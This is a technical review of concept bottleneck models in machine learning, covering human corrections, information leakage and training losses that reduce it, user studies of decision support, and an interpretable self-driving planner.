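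A plain bottleneck saved 79.8% of the work on its own and 81.9% when people checked up to three concepts on each deferred board. When people checked every concept, the model answered more boards but saved only 74.5%, although this figure varied a lot between runs. An ordinary network saved 2.6%. Lower image resolution hurt all the models because small errors add up over 27 concepts. If each concept is independently wrong 1% of the time, 24% of boards have at least one error, and this rises to 56% when the error rate is 3%.

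### When the person is wrong

Results with an oracle are an upper limit on what a fallible person can achieve with the same method. In the robot task, the simulated expert helped most when she corrected only one concept. With the rule's own concepts, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% after one correction, then fell to 86.0% when she corrected all the uncertain concepts. The later questions were about concepts the model was more likely to have right already, so her mistakes did more damage.

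It also matters which concepts a person gets wrong. The language model and the simulated expert were both right about 80% of the time, but the language model achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the expert. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it did no better than chance. Swapping their answers about knees swapped the gains too. Real experts are probably more like the language model, since they also find some concepts harder than others.

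For birds, replacing all of a good bottleneck model's concept scores with a careful observer's labels would probably make its answer less accurate. Saralajew and colleagues report 84% agreement between the workers' most certain labels and the class-level ones. At that rate, a person who described a photo accurately would differ from about 18 of the 112 class-level values f was trained on, while a good bottleneck model differs from three or four.

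Part of the problem is that a standard correction treats the user's answer as certain. Suppose the toy model's 0.9 for "bone spur" is a reliable probability, and a radiologist who is right 80% of the time reports no spur. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, her answer changes the odds of a spur from 9 to 1 to

9 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.25 to 1

so the probability is still 69%. A standard correction would set it to 0. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet account for users' uncertainty. Because it passes corrections on to related concepts, it would pass on a mistake as well.

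Huang and colleagues found that models that gained more from right corrections also lost more from wrong ones. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses this by training a model to decide when to leave a concept to an expert who may be wrong. For example, if the model assigns 95% probability to its prediction of a concept that the expert gets right 80% of the time, it should keep its own prediction. The model has to learn how reliable the expert is on each concept, so its developer needs examples of the expert's answers as well as the true values.

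## Deciding whether to remove leakage

Correcting a leaky model can make its answer worse even when the correction is right, as in the four-class example. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes another case, an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't separate them. But the encoder can score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and f can compare the two scores. Suppose a dog gets 0.95 for fur and 0.97 for tail (invented numbers). If a user confirms the fur, its score rises to 1 and the answer changes to "cat". If she then confirms the tail, both scores are 1 and no longer distinguish cats from dogs.

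Leakage also makes it hard to reconstruct why the model gave its answer. Both of the dog's scores are right, and a user would take the 0.02 difference for noise, but it determines the answer. To understand why, she would have to know how this particular encoder assigns scores.

A third worry is that leakage can hide shortcuts. If most cats in the training photos are indoors, the "fur" score could partly reflect whether there is a sofa, and the model would fail on outdoor cats. Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends leakage, accepts this concern but points out that any deep network can learn shortcuts. However, people use a bottleneck partly to find shortcuts, and leakage hides them under the name of a legitimate concept.

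### Hard concepts, predicted one after another

The oldest remedy is to train f on true concept values and give it only hard 0s and 1s. This usually lowers accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues identify two causes. The concept list may be incomplete, and the encoder predicts each concept separately, so it can't represent correlations between concepts. For example, if a bird's head is either red or black and the encoder separately gives each colour a 50% probability, its predictions imply a 25% chance that the head is both colours and a 25% chance that it is neither.

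Their autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in sequence, using the image and the values already chosen:

log p(c | x) = Σ log p(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_(k−1))

Once the program has drawn "red head" for a photo, it can give "black head" a probability near zero. It draws many complete lists of 0s and 1s this way, runs f on each and averages the answers. The encoder's uncertainty still affects the average, but f can't use it as extra information about the class. In the four-class example, f learned from true values that "present" means A or B with equal probability, so it gives A and B equal probability whether the encoder's score is 0.95 or 0.75.

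A correction can also update concepts earlier in the sequence, because the program gives more weight to the lists that fit the correction. Suppose half the lists contain "yellow crown", and the model gives "yellow body" a probability of 0.9 after a yellow crown and 0.3 otherwise. When a user confirms that the body is yellow, the lists with a yellow crown get 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% of the weight.

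*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports 76.1% task accuracy on CUB for the autoregressive model, compared with 64.4% for an ordinary hard model with independent training and 70.8% for a soft model with joint training. Much of the accuracy that hard models lose on CUB therefore comes from ignoring correlations between concepts.

Predicting concepts in sequence can't supply information that the list lacks. For incomplete lists, Havasi and colleagues add unnamed yes-or-no units, along with a small network that estimates those units from the named concepts alone. Users who need a complete explanation can switch to the estimates. The same model gives a completeness score,

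I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

which is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. In the four-class example, the concept has 1 of the 2 bits, so the score is 0.5. A developer can use this score to estimate how much a strict bottleneck would cost before building one.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that hard layers can still pass on unintended information through irrelevant concepts, as in the experiment with random planes.

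### Penalising everything except the concept

A plain bottleneck model's training rewards each score for predicting its concept, but nothing stops the score from containing more. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss. They add a penalty on I(Z_j;X|C_j), the information that score z_j has about the image once the true concept is known. Their training maximises the following, summed over the training examples:

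log q(y | z) + β Σ log q(c_j | z_j) − γ Σ KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j))

The first term rewards predicting the answer y from all the scores z. The second, weighted by β, rewards predicting each concept from its own score. Ordinary joint training uses only these two terms. The third, weighted by γ, penalises the difference between the distribution of the score given the image and a distribution that depends only on the concept label.

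For yes-or-no concepts, the encoder outputs a number, and the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The target distribution has the same spread and is centred on 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The KL term is then half the squared distance between the encoder's output and the target's centre. If the encoder outputs 4 for one red-headed species and 2 for another, f can use the "red head" score to distinguish them. Each output has a penalty of 1²/2 = 0.5, which pushes both towards 3, where the score no longer distinguishes the two species. A user who confirms a red head enters 3, so the percentile rule is unnecessary.

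To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known attributes off the concept list, then estimated how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the true concepts did. The table gives this reduction as a percentage of the total uncertainty, followed by task accuracy in per cent. The Shapes3D task is to name an object's shape, and its concepts give little information about shape.

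| Model | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Concept embeddings | 15.8 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 |
| Hard autoregressive | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Low penalty | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Medium penalty | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| High penalty | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

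The leakage figures for the hard model are misleadingly high because they describe its layer before rounding, while f receives only the rounded values. Its 29.7% accuracy on Shapes3D is roughly what the concepts support. The model with a low penalty classifies every shape correctly, so its scores must still contain the shape, even though they have lost most of the information about the omitted wall and floor colours. A low reading on this measure therefore doesn't show that the scores have stopped leaking the answer itself.

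The penalty reduced leakage much less on photographs. A high penalty hardly reduced it on CIFAR-10, and the reduction on CUB was not much larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy still fell by three or four points on both datasets, though concept accuracy on CUB fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult for varied images.

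Some leakage can be removed without hurting task performance. The plain model's scores on Shapes3D also contained information about the object's orientation, which is irrelevant to the task. Even the low penalty removed all of this information.

The penalty also made corrections more useful. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased a plain model's error. Models with a low or medium penalty generally improved the most, especially when users corrected only some of the concepts. On the animal dataset AwA2, where leakage was already low, corrections helped all the designs about equally.

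When concept labels are assigned per class, an encoder can satisfy this penalty without grounding its scores, because it can still recognise the species and output the concepts assigned to it.

### Two other penalties

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises I(X;C), the amount of information the scores carry about the image. The penalty limits this amount but doesn't specify which information to discard. On CUB, it raised the task accuracy of a soft joint model from 70.8% to about 72.6% and lowered its Oracle Impurity Score, which measures leakage between concepts, from 4.69 to 2.00. For a hard independent model, the impurity score hardly changed (3.77 to 3.69).

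An incomplete concept list affected the impurity score more than the penalty did. When the researchers removed the most predictive half of the concepts, the soft joint model's score rose to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.23 with it.

It's also unclear whether compression produced these gains, even if they are real. In some cases, the plain models had less information about the image than the penalised ones, the opposite of what the penalty should achieve. The researchers suggest that plain models discard useful information too. They tried six penalty weights, got inconclusive results and settled on 0.5.

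Moreau and colleagues penalise leakage about the answer directly in their model for news stories with pictures. Their loss squares the difference that the CTL measure uses:

[(I(ĉ_i;Y) − I(c_i;Y)) / H(Y)]²

Training requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the scores, so the method replaces each score with a small bell curve and estimates the mutual information from the sum of the curves. The loss squares the difference between the score's information about the answer and the true concept's, so it also penalizes a score that has less information than the concept. The weight of this loss rises gradually during training so that the model can learn the concepts first.

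Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" was higher for sports stories, as it should be, but it also separated technology, music and food stories from one another. Later, its distributions for those three classes nearly merged. The loss reduced leakage about the answer by 73%, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the loss doesn't target it. The model trained with this loss was the only one of the four compared that kept improving as concepts were corrected.

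The drop in accuracy is small partly because the task is easy, with 195 concepts for four classes. Also, the concept labels are similarity scores from other models. If those scores reveal the class for reasons unrelated to the concept, the loss trains the model to preserve that information.

### The case for keeping some leakage

When the concept list is incomplete, the image has information about the answer that the concepts lack, I(Y;X|C), and a faithful copy of the concepts can't contain it. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that an accurate model must get this information some other way, and that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that correcting a concept replaces one part of its representation, C̄_i, and leaves the rest, R_i, unchanged.

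Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

Localisation: I(Y;C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y;C_i | C_−i)

R stands for all the residuals together, Ĉ_−i for the representations of the other concepts, and C_−i for their true values. Sufficiency means that the residuals contain everything the image adds to the concepts. Localisation means that the replaceable part contributes as much information about the answer as the true concept does.

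The four-class model can meet both conditions if it has an unnamed unit that is 1 for B and D and 0 for A and C. The concept narrows the prediction to two classes, and the unit determines which one. Suppose the model misses the concept in an image of B and predicts D. When a user corrects the concept, the unit stays at 1 and the prediction changes to B. If the decimals of the concept score carried this information instead, the correction would erase it.

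To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the full-intervention loss:

L_int = average of Ltask(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the model's representation after the program has set every concept to its true value. The loss is the error that remains after this correction. If f is flexible enough and corrections change only the concept part, minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising I(Y;R|C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. Computing the loss takes only one extra run of f per example, and it added about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

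The loss does not enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from where its true value appears is simpler than also storing it elsewhere. In one experiment, he trained an ordinary network with the full-intervention loss but no concept loss, overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values when computing the loss. The units' own outputs came to predict those concepts with an average AUC of 81%, which supports the hypothesis.

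His main test uses CUB with 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed units and the full-intervention loss reached 73.3% task accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a strict model with independent training. Their average concept AUCs were almost the same, at 93.7% and 93.9%. The hybrid also responded better to corrections. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict model with every concept corrected.

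Without the full-intervention loss, corrections barely helped large hybrids and some other leaky models on this short list, though they did help when the list had all 112 concepts. On AwA2 with nine concepts, the loss made jointly trained plain models more accurate than strict ones before any corrections, but their accuracy fell as users corrected concepts. These models have no residual, so each correction erased leaked information.

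### What the weight overlap shows

Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights for each species to find out whether the hybrid uses concepts the way the strict model does. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. This was not significantly different from the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained with different random seeds. A hybrid without the full-intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the strict model.

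This is good evidence that the hybrid's largest weights are on named concepts, and mostly the same ones as in the strict model. It doesn't show that the unnamed units have little effect, because a unit contributes its weight times its activation, and the comparison leaves out activations. Named scores lie between 0 and 1, but unnamed activations have no fixed limits. A named concept with a weight of 3 can add at most 3 points to a species' total, while an unnamed unit with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 10 adds 5. Small contributions can also add up across 500 units.

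The accuracy figures suggest that the hybrid relies heavily on its unnamed units. It must be right on at least 49% of the photos that the strict model gets wrong, and better concept predictions are unlikely to explain this because the two models have nearly equal concept AUCs. A more direct test would replace the unnamed activations with values from other photos and count how many answers change, as Debot and Marra do.

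Espinosa Zarlenga argues that claims that leakage harms interpretability are unfalsifiable until someone defines interpretability. One testable definition is that a model is interpretable if the displayed concept values are enough to recompute its answer. A strict model with hard scores and a known f meets this definition, but the hybrid doesn't. He replies that with an incomplete concept list, even a strict model's predictions can't be fully explained. But the list does fully explain the strict model's answers, including the wrong ones, even though it can't fully explain the bird's species. His more persuasive argument is that a partial explanation of a fairly accurate model can be more useful than a full explanation of a model that is wrong more than half the time.

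### A correct value that makes the error larger

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledged that benign leakage alone doesn't guarantee useful corrections, because f also has to use the representation properly. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proves that correcting a concept can increase the expected squared error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

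Their proof uses one named concept and one omitted factor, each present half the time and independent of the other. With b = 10, for example, the answer is

y = concept + 10 × omitted factor

The model also has an unnamed unit, which is 1 if the omitted factor differs from the predicted concept and 0 if they match. The label predictor f recovers the factor by comparing this unit with the concept score.

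Suppose the concept and the factor are both present, so the correct answer is 11, but the model misses the concept. The predicted concept is 0 and the factor is 1, so the unit is 1. From these values, f correctly decodes the factor as present and outputs 10, which is 1 too low. A user then corrects the concept to 1, but the unit stays at 1. Because a unit of 1 means that the factor differs from the concept, f now decodes the factor as absent and outputs 1, which is 10 too low.

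If the model gets the concept wrong 1% of the time, correcting the concept raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1. Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the harm arbitrarily large, and making mistakes rarer brings sufficiency closer to exact.

The example shows that a developer can't infer from the two conditions alone that corrections are safe, but the theorem's scope is limited. The harm can grow without limit because the answer's scale is unbounded. In this construction, the correction never makes a right answer wrong, because the model was already wrong wherever the correction changes its answer. The share of exactly right answers is 99% both before and after the correction. The full-intervention loss would be lower if the unit stored the omitted factor directly, so the example doesn't show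 a failure of that loss.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

The full-intervention loss measures error only when every concept is correct. A user with 50 concepts will probably check only a few, and in the cat-and-dog example, confirming only the fur changes a right answer to a wrong one. Verghese and colleagues define harm as the average loss after correcting a set of concepts minus the average loss before any corrections. Harm is partial if the set leaves out some concepts.

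Their monotonic loss penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with S corrected)

S is a random set of concepts that the program has already corrected, and i is the next concept it corrects. If correcting the bill shape lowers the loss from 1.2 to 0.9, there is no penalty. If correcting the wing colour then raises the loss to 1.1, the penalty is 0.2. Because 50 concepts have too many subsets to try them all, the program samples five of these correction steps for each batch of training images. S can contain anywhere from no concepts to all but one.

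The monotonic loss can change f and the unnamed units but not the concept predictions. Otherwise, the model could lower the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately. The complete training loss is

L = Ltask + λ_c Lconcept + λ_int L_int + λ_mono L_mono

Verghese and colleagues tested it on CUB with 80 lists of 50 concepts, using the labels for individual photos. They gave each hybrid model 32 unnamed units and corrected its concepts in 512 random orders.

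| Result | Full-intervention loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful partial correction | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm, averaged over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Task accuracy | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.156 | 0.146 |

With neither loss, task accuracy was 77.9% and concept error was 0.141, so both kinds of training made the concept predictions slightly worse. The harm was greater when the concept list was less complete. Verghese and colleagues suggest that correcting a concept while the unnamed units stay fixed creates combinations that rarely occurred in f's training.

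The 91.2% includes even tiny increases, because it counts any rise in the average loss above 0.00000001. An increase of 0.0054 corresponds to lowering the probability of the right species from 60% to about 59.7%. These losses are averaged over all the test photos, so a correction could still do much more harm to the prediction for an individual photo.

Correction also helped very little. With the full-intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss by 0.0019. This may be because the unnamed units already supplied most of what f needed, and because CUB's photo-by-photo labels are noisy. A model could reduce the monotonic loss to zero by ignoring its named concepts, since corrections would then change nothing. Developers therefore need to check both that corrections do no harm and that they improve the answers.

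In experiments on synthetic data, the full-intervention loss mainly reduced harm after a complete correction, and the monotonic loss mainly reduced harm after a partial one. Both losses use programs that choose concepts in random order or correct all of them, but a real user would probably start with the concepts that look wrong or matter most.

### Choosing by use

If people will read the concepts as the reasons for an answer, the case for removing leakage is strong. A hard autoregressive model is a sensible starting point because f receives only concept values. If the completeness score is low, the developer should first look for missing concepts, since a penalty can't supply them. If accuracy is still too low, unnamed units may be justified, but the model should then show their total contribution to each answer.

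If users will mainly correct the model's concept predictions, leakage is acceptable as long as corrections don't erase or scramble the leaked information. It is safer to put that information in separate unnamed units or concept vectors than in the decimals of a concept score, and the full-intervention and monotonic losses can help f use them properly. The developer should measure accuracy after one, two and three corrections, in the order that users would make them, because a model that improves only after 50 corrections is of little use to someone who has time for three.

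If only accuracy matters, the developer has no general reason to remove leakage. The fair comparison is then with an ordinary network, which needs no concept labels and may be more accurate. Either model may still rely on shortcuts, so the developer should test both on images where the likely shortcuts fail, such as photographs of cats outdoors.

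## Testing whether people decide better with the concepts

In most correction experiments, a program looked up the true concept values. A real user has to notice that a concept value is wrong, know the right one, and decide whether to believe the model's new answer. Only a few experiments have tested whether people then make better decisions.

### What a fair test compares

A fair test randomly assigns people to four groups. One group works alone, one sees only the model's answer, one sees the answer and the concepts, and one sees both and can edit the concepts. Without the group that sees only the answer, researchers could credit the concepts with a benefit that came from the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it.

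Researchers also need to know how accurate the model is on its own, because people could just copy its answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that people tend to be substantially more accurate when they see AI predictions, but that it is less common for them to outperform the AI. In the paper's experiment, 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the prediction outperformed the AI.

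Another possible baseline is to collect the person's and the AI's judgements separately and then combine them. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), such a method was more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. In the one dataset with expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice didn't improve accuracy.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used all four groups in two online studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people tried to tell two sparrow species apart in photos from CUB. Each person classified ten items and got no feedback. The models had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight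 of the ten.

| Items | Alone | Answer only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

On emails, all three groups with help from the model were significantly more accurate than people working alone. On sparrows, only the two groups with concepts were. Neither group with concepts was significantly more accurate than the answer-only group in either study. Anyone who copied the model's answer every time would have scored 80%, only two or three points lower than the groups with concepts.

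The best evidence that showing people the concepts helps comes from the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047, where 0.05 is the usual limit), and people who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better on these emails than the answer-only group. The sparrow study didn't show the benefit. Its overall figures imply that, on sparrows the model got wrong, people were right roughly 69% of the time without help, 55% with the model's answer and 50% with the concepts.

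The studies also contained more model errors than users of the email model would normally see, since it was right 92.3% of the time on its full test set. The figures above imply that people who saw the concepts were right about 87% of the time when the model was right, compared with 68% when it was wrong. At those rates, they would score about 85% with a model that was right 92.3% of the time, well below what they would get by copying it. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers deliberately included difficult emails and people might rely more on a better model.

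### What editing added

People were more likely to change concepts the model had detected wrongly than ones it had detected correctly, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones.

About a third of the people in the editing group never made an edit (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, the editing group's accuracy on sparrows rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the answer-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). On emails, the editing group still had no significant advantage.

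The 86% is hard to interpret because it covers only the people who edited, and they may have been more motivated. The answer-only group probably included just as many unmotivated people, but the researchers couldn't identify and exclude them. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but argue that it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because excluding the same kind of people had no comparable effect on the email results. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, since effort may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

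Comparing the full groups avoids the problem. On sparrows, people who could edit scored 83% and people who could only look at the concepts scored 82%. If the whole difference came from the 65% who edited, editing raised their accuracy by about 1.5 points (1 / 0.65), far less than the seven-point gap between 79% and 86%.

People answered correctly for 88% of the sparrows for which they edited a concept, and 79% of the others. A significant difference remained among people who edited at least once, so it doesn't come only from careful people editing more. But people chose when to edit, and may have done so when the model's mistake was easy to see.

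Another reason editing could help more with sparrows than with emails is that even perfect corrections would have improved the email model's answers very little. With the true value of every concept, the email model's label predictor f got 93% of answers right, compared with 92.3% using the predicted concepts. The sparrow model's f got every test photo right with the true values, compared with 81.4% using predicted ones.

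### When concepts might help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help under three conditions:

- Users are uncertain about the right answer.
- The concepts are objective and easy to understand.
- Users are willing to interact with the model.

These conditions are plausible, but the two studies can't separate their effects, because the sparrow task was less familiar than the email task and also had clearer concepts. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed 90% of the time on sparrows and 74% on emails.

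Some of the sparrow concepts also had misleading names. Bogani and colleagues chose photos that showed all the relevant body parts, to avoid known faults in CUB's labels, but they renamed concepts to make them easier to interpret. Participants saw the score trained on "brown crown" labelled as "crested head", and a score trained on nape colour labelled as "warm-coloured eyebrow". Participants who looked for a crest were checking for something the encoder had not learned to detect.

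The researchers also excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited from the sparrow analysis, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 had been working alone. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look less useful than it was. After the first 400 recruits, the researchers no longer assigned people entirely at random, because they wanted to fill the depleted groups. Analysing only the first 400 gave the same results.

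### Confidence and trust

On sparrows, people who could edit concepts were more confident in their answers than people working alone, with a median rating of 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Confidence didn't differ significantly on emails.

Overall trust in the model was also similar across the groups. But when Bogani and colleagues counted only the people who had edited, answers to one of the eight trust questions differed in both studies. These people agreed less than the answer-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice. The median ratings, out of 7, were 3.5 against 4 on emails and 4 against 5 on sparrows. The lower ratings weren't better calibrated, because the model's 80% accuracy was higher than that of people working alone in both studies.

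Seeing wrong concepts may have made people doubt the model's correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of sparrows that the model classified correctly, people who could only look at the concepts had 28% lower odds of answering correctly with each additional wrong concept. People who could edit the concepts showed no such decline. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the decline in the first group was not significant by itself.

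### How many concepts people can check

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to avoid overloading people. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested longer lists with 125 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker looked at photos of scenes, marked which concepts were present, and guessed which of four classes a model had predicted. The screen added up the weights of the marked concepts to give each class a score. A comparison group saw example images from each class instead of concepts.

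| Explanation | Present concepts found | Median time per photo | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People took more time and missed more concepts when the lists of concepts were longer. They predicted the model's answer only slightly better with concepts than with example images, partly because missing concepts sometimes left the wrong class with the highest score.

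When asked how many concepts they would like in an explanation, 82% of the workers picked 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% picked 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32, whereas someone correcting a standard bird model would have 112 concepts to check. The limit of 32 reflects what people prefer more than what they can do accurately, since even with eight concepts they missed over a quarter of those present.

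### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested a bottleneck model with 12 doctors and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten skin photos with the model, which had 22 concepts and correctly diagnosed 70% of the photos. Everyone could edit the concepts, and half also saw saliency maps.

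The participants were right 78.3% of the time, but no group worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped. Seven of the 12 participants made 93 edits between them, and only 14 of those edits changed the model's answer. Participants who made edits were about as accurate as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). Those with saliency maps scored 81.7% and the rest 75.0%, but the difference was not significant in such a small sample.

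Participants agreed with the model 81.8% of the time on photos where they made no edits. Furby and colleagues interpret this as too much trust in a model that was right only 70% of the time. The agreement could also arise because the same photos were difficult for both the doctors and the model.

A larger study had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from an accurate or a less accurate model. Showing the concepts raised the share of best moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the less accurate one. The combined improvement was significant (p = 0.042), although each of the eight groups had only 13 people and the test could detect only an improvement. People who edited concepts didn't play significantly better than those who didn't. Participants always played their one game without the model first, so their later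 improvement could come partly from practice.

Other evidence from clinicians is encouraging but also comes from small samples. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants at six hospitals, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions. A study of seven radiologists reported that they scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive concepts.

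### Predicting a self-driving car

Concepts can also help people anticipate what a machine will do. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) to show a driver concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" while the car drives itself. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described CW-Net, and the study appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

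The network fits into the middle of an existing planner, the neural network that chooses the car's path. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains that the network predicts concepts from the planner's internal activations, and the last part of the planner then uses those concepts to choose the path. The researchers trained the network on 130 million labelled driving scenes and to imitate the original planner's decisions. Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), reports that driving performance differs from that of leading planners by under 1%.

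Tomov writes that the planner acts only on the concepts, which would make it a strict bottleneck. But the preprint includes a parallel version with a side channel, where the displayed concepts may be only part of the reason for a decision.

In one road test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. That concept was inaccurate but still helped the driver predict what the car would do, whereas a radiologist needs a concept such as "bone spur" to describe the knee accurately.

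In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, but the display indicated that the planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist. The driver became more cautious, and a later analysis confirmed that a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. Even a strict bottleneck inside the planner couldn't have fully explained the stop, because the emergency system acted outside the planner.

The preprint describes three such events on the road, which are useful as case studies but too few to measure an average benefit. It also reports an online study with 120 people. According to MIT News, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour in situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News also reports that the large training set lets the network identify concepts accurately in many settings. However, a driver who took the display as a description of the road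 would have been misled when it showed a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. Better predictions don't guarantee safer driving either, since a driver may have only seconds to read the display and take over.
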